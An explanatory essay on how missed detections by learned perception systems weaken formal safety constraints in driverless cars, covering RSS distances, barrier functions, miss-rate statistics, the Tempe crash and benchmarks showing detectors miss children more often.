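# How the blind spots of learned perception weaken safety constraints

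## What a safety constraint knows about the world

A safety constraint is a rule that limits what a machine may do. For example, a driverless car may have to stay able to stop before any person in its path, and a factory robot may have to slow down when a worker comes within reach. Engineers value such rules because they are short and anyone can check the software against them. But applying these rules requires people's positions, which many modern machines get from a detector, a model that has learned from examples to identify and locate objects in sensor data. If the detector fails to report a person who is present, an error called a miss or false negative, the machine can follow its rule exactly and still hit that person.

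A detector may miss some people more often than others, depending on body size, clothing, darkness, rain, distance and the vehicle's speed, but this has to be tested. Where miss rates do differ, the same rule protects some people less, and the difference may not appear in the machine's own records. Most of the evidence comes from driving, because cars with such detectors already share the streets with the public. The same problem arises with aircraft and industrial machines.

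### From the pedestrian to the brakes

A woman steps off the kerb at night in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The car's camera records an image, its radar measures distances with radio waves, and its lidar measures them with laser pulses. A detector turns this data into a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the entries from one frame to the next to estimate her speed and direction, and it can keep her on the list if the detector misses her for a few frames. A planner then chooses a path and a speed for the car. The safety constraint checks this plan against the list, and it restricts the plan or applies the brakes if the car would come too close to a listed object.

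Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* describes this arrangement for an open-source checker that implements Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of rules for safe distances. The perception software supplies a model of the world, and the checker uses that model to limit the commands that reach the vehicle's controls. Users have to write the code that turns perception output into the checker's input.

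*Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes how this comparison works in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Automatic emergency braking brakes a car without the driver when a collision is near. Autoware's module finds the nearest obstacle on the car's predicted path and compares the gap with a safe distance. For an obstacle with no speed along the car's path, the safe distance is the distance the car travels before it starts to brake, plus its braking distance, plus a margin. The default settings are a response time of 1 second, braking at 3 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres. At 10 metres per second, this gives 10 + 16.7 + 2 = 28.7 metres. If the woman is on the predicted path and nearer than that, the module signals an emergency stop.

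If she is missing from the list, the nearest obstacle is, say, a broken-down van 60 metres ahead. Sixty metres is more than 28.7, so the car drives on. The arithmetic is correct, and the log contains no violation.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, write down the general form. In a large class of braking controllers, each object *o* on the list *S* imposes a demand *d*(*o*), which is zero if the object calls for no braking, and the largest demand sets the action:

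action = *q*( max of *d*(*o*) over all *o* in *S* ), where the maximum over an empty list is 0.

The function *q* turns the demand into a step such as "keep going", "decelerate" or "brake hard". A missed person contributes no term to the maximum. Intel's checker has much the same structure. *ad-rss-lib Realization* describes how the checker tests the car against each object separately and then selects the most severe response. If the woman has no entry, the checker doesn't test the car against her and so produces no response to her.

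The formula also shows that a miss is dangerous only when reporting the person would have changed the action. If a truck beside her already requires hard braking, her absence from the list does not change the action.

The tracker can compensate for some missed detections, but only of someone the detector has already reported. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead, which the tracker drops after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be one in a hundred trillion. Real misses are not independent, because their causes, such as a dark coat or rain on the lens, persist from frame to frame.

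Some designs bypass the learned detector. Autoware's module can identify obstacles directly from lidar points, so it can serve as a fail-safe when other modules do not detect an object in time. But with the default settings it discards any cluster that has fewer than ten points or no point higher than 10 centimetres, so it can miss obstacles too.

Others replace the chain with one network trained to turn camera images directly into driving commands, which is called end-to-end driving. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), systems with separate modules are still the most common on the road. Even systems in which a large learned model does the driving tend to produce a list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the robotaxi company's model also outputs objects, partly so that software can validate its safety while the car drives.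 Waymo (2026) has since described a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. The rule-based guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) attaches to any end-to-end model that exposes its signals about the scene. How well a second layer protects a person the driving system missed depends on where it gets its view of the road, because a layer that relies on the same detections has the same gaps.

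A constraint can also fail to act when a person is on the list but the entry puts them in the wrong place. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Investigators from the NTSB, the US transport accident agency, found that radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her tracking history, and it predicted that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, whose job was to step in, had been looking down until about a second before the crash. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g there, which gives a stopping distance of about 22 metres from 44 mph. The car was more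 than 100 metres away when radar first detected her.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, set out the standard vocabulary. A detector proposes many boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software keeps only those that score above a confidence threshold. A box close enough to a real object counts as a correct detection. A real object without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a real object is a false alarm, or false positive. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports:

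recall = correct detections / (correct detections + misses)

The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the reported objects that really exist.

Engineers choose the threshold, and a lower one means fewer missed objects but more false alarms. *Safe Perception* (2022) gives counts for PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 90 objects and raised 9 false alarms. At 0.2, it missed 20 and raised 115. With thresholds of 0.3 or lower, most of the objects still missed were partly or fully hidden behind something else, but one was a cyclist in plain view. Lowering the threshold recovers people the detector scored weakly, but not those it gave almost no score.

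A false alarm can make a car brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist while another car is close behind. Specifications therefore address both false alarms and misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system, requires the system to identify pedestrians whenever radar puts a collision less than 4 seconds away, and to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, to guard against "ghost braking". *Vision Zero* (2019) described ordinary AEB as tuned for extremely few false alarms, which leads to more misses. Concern about false alarms can also delay braking after the car has recognised a hazard. Uber feared false alarms, so it had programmed its car to hold back emergency braking for one second after recognising a hazard. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before impact.

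A designer can also make the opposite choice and accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer obstacles. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a camera check that confirms or rejects obstacles for an emergency brake, with a threshold set well below the value that best balanced these two errors. Recall was 99.4%. In the evening recordings, the check confirmed every real obstacle, but nearly three in four of its confirmations were false because street lamps and reflective surfaces added misleading edges to the image. Drivers might soon switch off such a system and lose its protection, despite the high recall. End-to-end driving models involve a similar tradeoff. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), a lower confidence threshold for full braking led to fewer collisions with vehicles, but the cars completed less of their routes because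 they braked unnecessarily.

### What an average hides

A threshold has to work in all the conditions in which the machine operates. Developers specify these conditions as the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". It can include limits on place, weather and time of day. Uber's domain in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 mph but set no limit on lighting, so it allowed the car's night-time drive.

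A domain that wide contains many conditions, meaning sets of circumstances, such as a particular time of day, weather and distance, that can change recall. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that two earlier studies tuned thresholds on familiar data and applied them to changed data, and that neither approach guarantees a particular miss rate once the weather or the place is different.

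People differ too. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in a large majority, 95% of everyone it meets, and 10% of the pedestrians in a subgroup that makes up the other 5%. A subgroup here is a set of people who share some feature that can change recall, such as children. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.95% + 0.50% = 1.45%.

A developer could truthfully report a recall of 98.55%. The detector misses 145 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 50 of those 145 are among the 500 people in the subgroup. The subgroup is 5% of the pedestrians but accounts for about a third of the misses.

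An improvement in the overall miss rate can be just as misleading. If the developer halves the miss rate for the majority and leaves the subgroup's unchanged, the overall rate falls by about a third, from 1.45% to 0.975%, but the people at greatest risk are as exposed as before. The average also depends on who is in the test data. On a street where the subgroup makes up 20% of pedestrians, the original detector would miss 2.8% of all pedestrians, nearly twice the published figure.

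Most benchmarks add a further layer of averaging by ranking detectors on average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds, whereas a car in service runs at the ones its engineers chose. Ceccarelli and Montecchi object that this score also gives a car on a collision course the same weight as one driving away. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone directly in front of the vehicle matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings, in which a detector reported five of the nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%. One of the four objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car could have killed,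 and neither figure distinguishes that miss from a harmless one.

### Broken parts, wrong rules and parts that do not perceive

A car can hit a pedestrian because something in it fails, such as a camera, the software or a brake line. It can also hit her because the engineers wrote a bad rule, such as one that sets too short a following distance. In a third kind of failure, every part works as designed and every rule is sensible, but the detector does not report her, and this blind spot in perception keeps a sound constraint from protecting her.

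The standards body ISO (2022) makes the same three-way distinction. Faults in electrical and electronic systems fall under an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without such faults. It divides their causes into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies, which are limits on what the technology can do. It lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly as one source of these hazards, and notes that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

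Perception failures are not always easy to separate from faults in specification or design. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) discusses a car that passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out between two of them. A better detector would not help while she is hidden. The rule was wrong because the specification should have covered hidden areas and the people who may be in them. The Tempe crash involved both perception and design. Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure. The system's unstable classification of the pedestrian was a perception failure. Discarding her tracking history each time her classification changed was a design decision, as was not assuming any destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

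Misses explain only a minority of collisions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that undetected objects accounted for 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions among the end-to-end planners in the study, and objects the planner had detected for 71% to 85%. Misses are especially hard for the system itself to notice, though. A self-test can find a dead camera and a careful reader can find a bad rule, but a miss can be found only if someone or something other than the detector knows who was there.

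### Where knowledge of the missing people comes from

In image benchmarks, people label every pedestrian in recorded pictures. Researchers can then compare thousands of pedestrians by size, clothing or light, but no car brakes, so the result is a miss rate rather than a collision rate. On a test track, engineers place the dummy themselves, so they know where it is and can watch whether the car stops, but they can test only a few dummies in a few kinds of weather. Crash investigations deal with real people and real consequences, but they seldom count the pedestrians whom the same cars detected without incident, so it is hard to derive a rate from them.

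In a hazard analysis, engineers reason in advance about the conditions in which a detector could fail. This gives them a list of things to test, but not how often the failures happen. Runtime monitors are components that watch the perception system in use and warn, slow or stop the machine. Experiments with them can measure how many misses they could catch and how many needless stops they would cause. Statistical methods turn test counts into an upper limit on the remaining risk, if the tests resemble actual use. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and an outside auditor can then ask which people and conditions the tests left out.

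## How a miss passes through a safety guarantee

Some safety constraints come with a mathematical proof that a machine following them cannot cause a collision. The proof assumes, among other things, that the perception input meets a stated standard, so the guarantee holds only when it does. Two well-known examples of such constraints are the minimum distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the control barrier function, which engineers use to keep robots, aircraft and cars within safe limits. Both can tolerate an error in a person's reported position, because the machine can keep a little further away, but they have no similar remedy when the detector misses the person entirely.

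### The minimum distance of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics that engineers could verify. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance for a car that follows another vehicle. In shorter notation, it is

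*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

The following car has speed *v*, and the vehicle in front has speed *w*. During its response time *ρ*, the following car might accelerate at up to *a*, and it then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The vehicle in front can brake at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake, in the worst case that it speeds up the whole time. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the braking distance of the vehicle in front, which is subtracted because that vehicle also moves forward before it stops. A negative result counts as zero.

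For a woman standing in the road, *w* is zero. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, needs 26.7 metres to stop if it does not accelerate before braking. This is Autoware's safe distance without its 2-metre margin. If the car might accelerate by 2 metres per second squared during the response time, the distance grows to 35 metres. RSS also allows for the woman's movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing pedestrian could set off in any direction. With their example values, she covers 50 centimetres before she stops again, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her.

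The rule also requires a reaction, called the "proper response". Once the gap is shorter than *d*, the following car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at no less than *b*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that two cars travelling in the same direction do not collide if they start at a safe distance and keep to these limits. It treats two cars approaching each other in one lane the same way, except that both cars must brake.

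These theorems concern pairs of road users, so they do not cover a person the car has not detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the car causes no accidents "from a Planning perspective". They deal with sensing separately, by testing it on large labelled datasets and having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* makes a less careful claim, that a car which applies RSS "will never cause an accident", and does not mention perception in that sentence.

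### Barrier functions and bounded errors

A control barrier function sets a similar limit for any machine whose motion follows known equations. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the standard version. The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the machine and its surroundings. It changes according to

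d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *u* is the control input, for example a brake command. The function *f* describes how the state changes on its own, and *g* how the control input affects it. Another function, *h*, separates safe states from unsafe ones: *h*(*x*) is zero or more in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one. It is a control barrier function if every safe state allows some control input for which

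d*h*/d*t* > −*α*(*h*(*x*))

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The safety value *h* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it may not fall any further. According to the theorem, a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe if its controller always respects this limit and its commands do not jump when the state changes slightly. In practice, a filter takes the command that the machine's ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

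Suppose a car could change its speed *v* instantly and had to stay at least 2 metres away from a woman standing *D* metres ahead. Then *h* = *D* − 2, and *h* falls at the rate *v*. With *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the rule is *v* ≤ 0.5(*D* − 2). The car may drive at up to 10 metres per second when she is 22 metres away and up to 5 metres per second when she is 12 metres away, and it must stand still at 2 metres.

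This calculation needs the true distance, whereas a camera provides only an estimate. Dean and colleagues therefore tighten the condition:

d*h*/d*t* − *ε*(*y*) × (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x̂*))

Here *y* is the measurement, such as a camera image, and *x̂* is the state that the learned model estimates from it. The left side also uses *x̂*. *ε*(*y*) is the largest error the estimate can have, and ‖*u*‖ is the size of the control input. The three constants are the maximum rates at which parts of the condition can change with the state: *L*₁ for the part of d*h*/d*t* that does not depend on *u*, *L*₂ for *α*(*h*), and *L*₃ for the factor that multiplies *u*. If the error never exceeds *ε*(*y*) and suitable commands exist, a controller that follows the tighter rule keeps the real machine safe.

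In the example, *L*₁ and *L*₃ are zero and *L*₂ is 0.5, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ 0.5(*D̂* − 2 − *ε*), where *D̂* is the estimated distance. If the estimate is 22 metres and may be wrong by 1 metre, the car has to slow from 10 to 9.5 metres per second. If the woman is really only 21 metres away, 9.5 is the speed the original rule allows.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to stay upright. They trained a model on 800 labelled images to estimate the Segway's position and tilt from a camera. The Segway left the safe range of tilt with the ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the robust version, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error was slightly bigger in the robust run (0.201) than in the ordinary one (0.183), so better estimates do not explain the difference.

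The theorem assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, and that someone knows a limit on the error which holds at every point. Machine learning more often reports an average error, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge. They use a simplified model in which the limit is

*Lγ* + *σ* / √*n*

where *L* and *σ* are constants and *n* is the number of training examples whose state lies within a distance *γ* of the current one. With 100 such examples, the second term is *σ*/10. With one it is *σ*, and with none there is no finite limit at all. Their examples differ in position and tilt, but the same reasoning suggests that a detector's error is hardest to limit for the clothing, postures and lighting that were rare in training, which is why some later barrier functions widen their margin when an input looks unfamiliar.

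### Why no margin covers a missing person

If the detector places the woman 1 metre too far away, the error is 1 metre, and a metre of extra distance makes up for it. If it does not report her, there is no estimated distance to correct. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, treat the perceived distance to an undetected object as infinite. In their terms, an error of this kind matters for safety if

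perceived distance > required distance > real distance

Suppose the woman is 20 metres away and RSS requires 35. The car still brakes if perception reports 21 metres. But a miss is equivalent to reporting an infinite distance, so the car does not brake. No finite margin can absorb that error, and with an infinite margin the car could never move.

Recording her presence as 1 and her absence as 0 would keep the error from exceeding 1, but the robust barrier function also requires the condition to change gradually with the state. When a 0 turns into a 1, the permitted speed can drop at once from full speed to a standstill, and no finite constant *L* describes such a jump. A 0 also contains no position, so a margin against a wrong 0 would have to protect a person standing anywhere on the road.

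Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule like that for areas hidden from the car's sensors, such as the space behind a parked van. In its strictest form, the rule would treat every hidden spot as if it contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. They rejected this because it makes driving far too defensive, and looked for milder assumptions. Even those help only where the system registers that its view is blocked. They don't help when the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, because the system then treats that part of the road as empty.

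The guarantee can therefore be no better than the chance that its assumption about perception is true. Let *A* mean that perception meets the assumption during an approach to a pedestrian. If everything else in the proof also holds, the car causes no collision when *A* is true, so

P(collision) = P(collision | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The proof does not determine either factor on the right. If P(not *A*) were one in a million for an adult in daylight and one in a hundred for a child in a dark coat, the theorem would be equally valid for both, but the child would be in far more danger.

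### From missed frames to a crash

A single missed frame rarely breaks the assumption for long enough to matter, because the tracker keeps the object on the list. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe how to calculate a crash rate from errors in single frames. They start with a driving situation in which a particular mistake by the car would end in a crash, then work out which sequences of detection errors, called misperception patterns, would cause that mistake. The crash rate for one pattern is the product of how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs in it, and how often a crash then follows.

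Rain, light and an object's colour or size can all change the second factor, so Salay and colleagues calculate it separately for each condition and add up the results:

P(pattern) = sum over all conditions of P(pattern | condition) × P(condition)

Tests of the detector measure misses in single frames, so the remaining step is to connect the pattern to those frames. The formula for this, called a "linking expression", turns the miss rate per frame into a limit on the probability of the whole pattern.

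Their worked case is the stopped car ahead that the tracker drops after 9 misses in a row. The figure of 5 further misses before a crash comes from physics and simulation. The approaching car drives at 40 km/h and can brake at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared. If it stops braking and accelerates at the worst moment, 19.65 metres before the stopped car, an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough to make the collision unavoidable. At 10 frames per second, that is 5 frames. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues count any approach with at least 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if *p* is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the linking expression is

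P(pattern) ≤ sum from *k* = 14 to 55 of C(55, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *k*)

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55.

They took the miss rates from tests of the lidar detector PointPillars on KITTI:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit on miss rate | Upper limit on P(pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
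| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The limit on the miss rate is about 1.6 times as high for crowded scenes as for ordinary ones, but the limit on the pattern is about 180 times as high. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, and their limit is higher only because 67 frames leave a lot of room for sampling error. With a stopped car every 500 metres, the combined result allows about one crash in 125 hours of driving.

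Even this limit depends on misses being independent. Salay and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for typical cars, but they expect that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will keep missing it in all the following frames. If the 6.7% in ordinary scenes came entirely from cars that the detector never recognises, about 1 approach in 15 would contain the pattern, compared with 1 in 87,000 under independence.

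*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* avoids the problem by counting every single-frame miss of the car ahead as a crash. For a camera detector tested in varied weather and light, this gives a limit of 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, over 2,000 times the figure of Salay and colleagues. The detectors and recordings differ, so the cautious counting explains only part of the gap. But the comparison does show that an engineer who knows nothing about how misses follow one another must choose between a limit that may be false and one too high to be of much use.

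Oboril and colleagues start from the other end and ask how rare misses must be for a car to match human drivers. Their model multiplies the rate of misses that could cause severe injury, *λ*ₘ, by the share of driving time in which such a miss would lead to a collision, *p*ₛ:

mean time between failures = 1 / (*λ*ₘ × *p*ₛ)

Oboril and colleagues derived a *p*ₛ of about 20% from drone recordings of German motorways. Human drivers on those roads have one severe accident in roughly 130,000 hours. With that *p*ₛ, a target of 100,000 hours between collisions would allow one severe miss in about 20,000 hours. When they ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft, a ride-hailing company, they found 17 frames with severe misses, or 12.1 per hour. At that rate, the model predicts a collision every 0.4 hours. PointPillars was a research detector that used only lidar and had a recall of around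 90%, and they expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

The 17 frames belonged to only 3 separate misses. If the model counted misses instead of frames, the time between collisions would rise to about 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues say they treat every frame as a new situation and plan to include duration in later work. They also assume that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere, which is doubtful. Salay and colleagues point out that rain and poor visibility are more likely when the road is slippery, so the detector may perform worst when the car needs the longest distance to stop.

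How long a miss lasts also matters in simulation. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested a simulated car following another vehicle on a highway, temporarily removing the vehicle ahead from the perception output. Dropouts longer than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs, compared with none in the same scenario without dropouts. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the gap shrank to less than 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

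### Speed and repeated misses

How long a car has to detect a pedestrian depends on its speed. Suppose its detector processes 10 frames a second and can recognise a pedestrian from 40 metres away, and the car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after a detection and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/14 metres to stop. A detection can prevent the collision only if the frame was recorded while the pedestrian was at least that far away.

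| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance left for detection | Usable frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 25.6 m | 23 |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 11.8 m | 7 |
| 80 km/h | 46.4 m | none | 0 |

Above about 73 km/h, this car cannot stop in time even if it detects the pedestrian in the first frame. Detection still helps, since a car travelling at 80 km/h that reacts at 40 metres slows to about 34 km/h before hitting her. But preventing the impact would require a longer detection range or a lower speed, because no improvement in recall within those 40 metres would be enough.

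At 60 km/h, the detector has 7 frames in which to detect a pedestrian. If it misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, the chance that it misses her in all 7 is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. For a pedestrian in darker clothes whom it misses in 40% of frames, the chance is 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 610. Doubling the miss rate per frame therefore makes a miss in all 7 frames 2⁷ = 128 times as likely. These figures assume that the frames are independent and ignore that both pedestrians become easier to see as the car gets closer.

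If misses are fully correlated, the detector detects a person either in every frame or in none. The chance of failure is then 20% for the first pedestrian and 40% for the second. The second pedestrian's risk is only twice the first's, but both are in far greater danger than before. The darker clothes lead to about 16 additional failures in 10,000 approaches if misses are independent, and 2,000 if they are fully correlated. If the 7 frames are equivalent to two independent frames, the chances of failure are 4% and 16%.

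How much slowing down helps also depends on the correlation between misses. At 40 km/h the car has 23 usable frames, and with independent misses the chance of missing even the second pedestrian in all of them is below one in a billion. With full correlation it is still 40%, because the detector makes the same mistake in the additional frames. In that case, the lower speed can prevent a collision only if the detector finds her at closer range. Otherwise, it just makes the impact less severe.

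Real detectors lie between the two extremes, and the available evidence is indirect. The three severe misses that Oboril and colleagues found lasted an average of almost 6 frames. With a recall of 90% and independent frames, the average would be 1.1. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle directly ahead that a detector using lidar and camera missed for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. That detector found 60% of the cars in the collection, so if frames were independent, the probability of 38 misses in a row would be below one in a quadrillion. In another recording, none of its detections matched a car in its lane for about 16 seconds.

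Some of this may be an effect of the scoring, since Kaul and colleagues count a car as missed if its reported position is more than 2 metres off. The examples are also few and conspicuous, and all involve vehicles. They show that misses cannot generally be assumed independent, but not how strongly misses are typically correlated, least of all for pedestrians in particular clothes or light.

### Weighting misses by their consequences

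Since only some frames can prevent a collision, a detector's developers can concentrate on those. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, did this for a system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and then climbs or descends to avoid them. They calculated how much future harm to expect after a miss and after a detection in each situation. The difference is the weight of a miss:

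weight = risk after a miss − risk after a detection

The weight is small when the other aircraft is far away, because the system will have more chances to see it, and also when it is too late to avoid a collision. It is greatest when there is just enough time left to act. In the example of the car at 60 km/h, this is when the pedestrian is just over 28 metres away.

Corso and colleagues used these calculations to add the risk to the quantity that the detector learns to minimise, and to produce more training images of situations with a high weight. They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the aircraft flew in straight lines until the system intervened. If neither aircraft had changed course, each encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, where the aircraft come within 50 metres of each other vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same moment. The new training images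 reduced near collisions by 33% compared with an ordinary detector. Changing the learning objective alone helped only slightly, and both measures together achieved a 37% reduction. Corso and colleagues stress that their method gives no safety guarantee.

For cars, Kaul and colleagues weight a miss by the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment while the object was missing. If the object moves at constant speed, the braking needed in a given frame is

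braking = Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* × *t*))

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car that approaches a standing person at 60 km/h needs to brake at 4.0 metres per second squared from 40 metres away and at 9.3 from 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues class values below 2 as safe and values above 6 as an imminent danger.

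When this measure was applied to three perception systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, between 70% and 84% of the objects that the systems missed at some point were in the safe class. The ranking of the systems also depends on the type of error. The system that combined lidar and camera raised by far the fewest false alarms but missed the most cars, and 919 of its misses would have required braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, compared with 696 for the system with the fewest. All three ran at the same confidence threshold, but the same threshold can produce a different balance between misses and false alarms in each system.

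The counts of dangerous misses are upper limits because Kaul and colleagues include any object that could conceivably reach the car, without checking lanes or kerbs. About 90% of the cars in the two most serious classes were outside the car's path. The researchers recommend the measure for finding misses that deserve a closer look, not for certifying a vehicle. It only works if someone has labelled the missed objects, so a car cannot calculate it while driving.

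A weighted score is still an average, so it can hide a poorly detected subgroup just as plain recall can. Corso and colleagues base their weights on the other aircraft's position and motion, but not on how hard it is to see. Kaul and colleagues report results for cars and trucks only.

An engineer can use this theory to identify which miss rates are needed, but has to measure them on recordings or on the road. For the car at 60 km/h, the most important one is the share of approaches in which the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame between 40 and 28 metres away, counted separately for children, for people in dark clothes, and for night and rain.

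## Image benchmarks that measure who is missed

Researchers compare miss rates between groups of people by adding labels such as "child" or "adult" to existing boxes around pedestrians in street images. Since 2019 they have done this for age, gender, skin tone, posture, light and weather. In all three of the studies below that compare children with adults, the detectors did worse on children. The results for skin tone are small or contradictory, and the best-known figure, from 2023, disappeared when its authors revised their paper.

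Before anyone can count misses, a program has to decide whether a detector's box belongs to a labelled person. It compares the two boxes by their overlap, also called intersection over union:

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

An overlap of at least 0.5 usually counts as a detection. Suppose the annotator's box around a woman is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and the detector's box is the same except that it ends 60 pixels above her feet. The overlap is 14,000 / 20,000 = 0.7, so she counts as detected. Under a stricter limit of 0.75, she counts as missed and the box counts as a false alarm.

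### Children and the pixels they fill

In an early comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled people by age and gender in the test images of INRIA, a collection of pictures of people in streets and other urban places. Brandão compared miss rates using published results for 33 detection methods. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, by 7 percentage points on average. (The paper prints this gap as "0.07 percentage points", but its ratios show that 0.07 is a fraction.) This evidence is thin because the test set contained only 589 people, 7% of them children, so a 7-point gap corresponds to about three children. Also, only two of the 33 methods were deep neural networks, the kind engineers use now. Women's miss rates were 1 point higher than men's, which could easily have been chance.

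*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison with eight neural networks and far more people. It used 8,311 pictures from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which comes from New York and the San Francisco area. Two annotators independently judged each person's age group and gender, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children. The first four detectors in the table recognise many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians.

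| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, by an average of 20.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the combinations.

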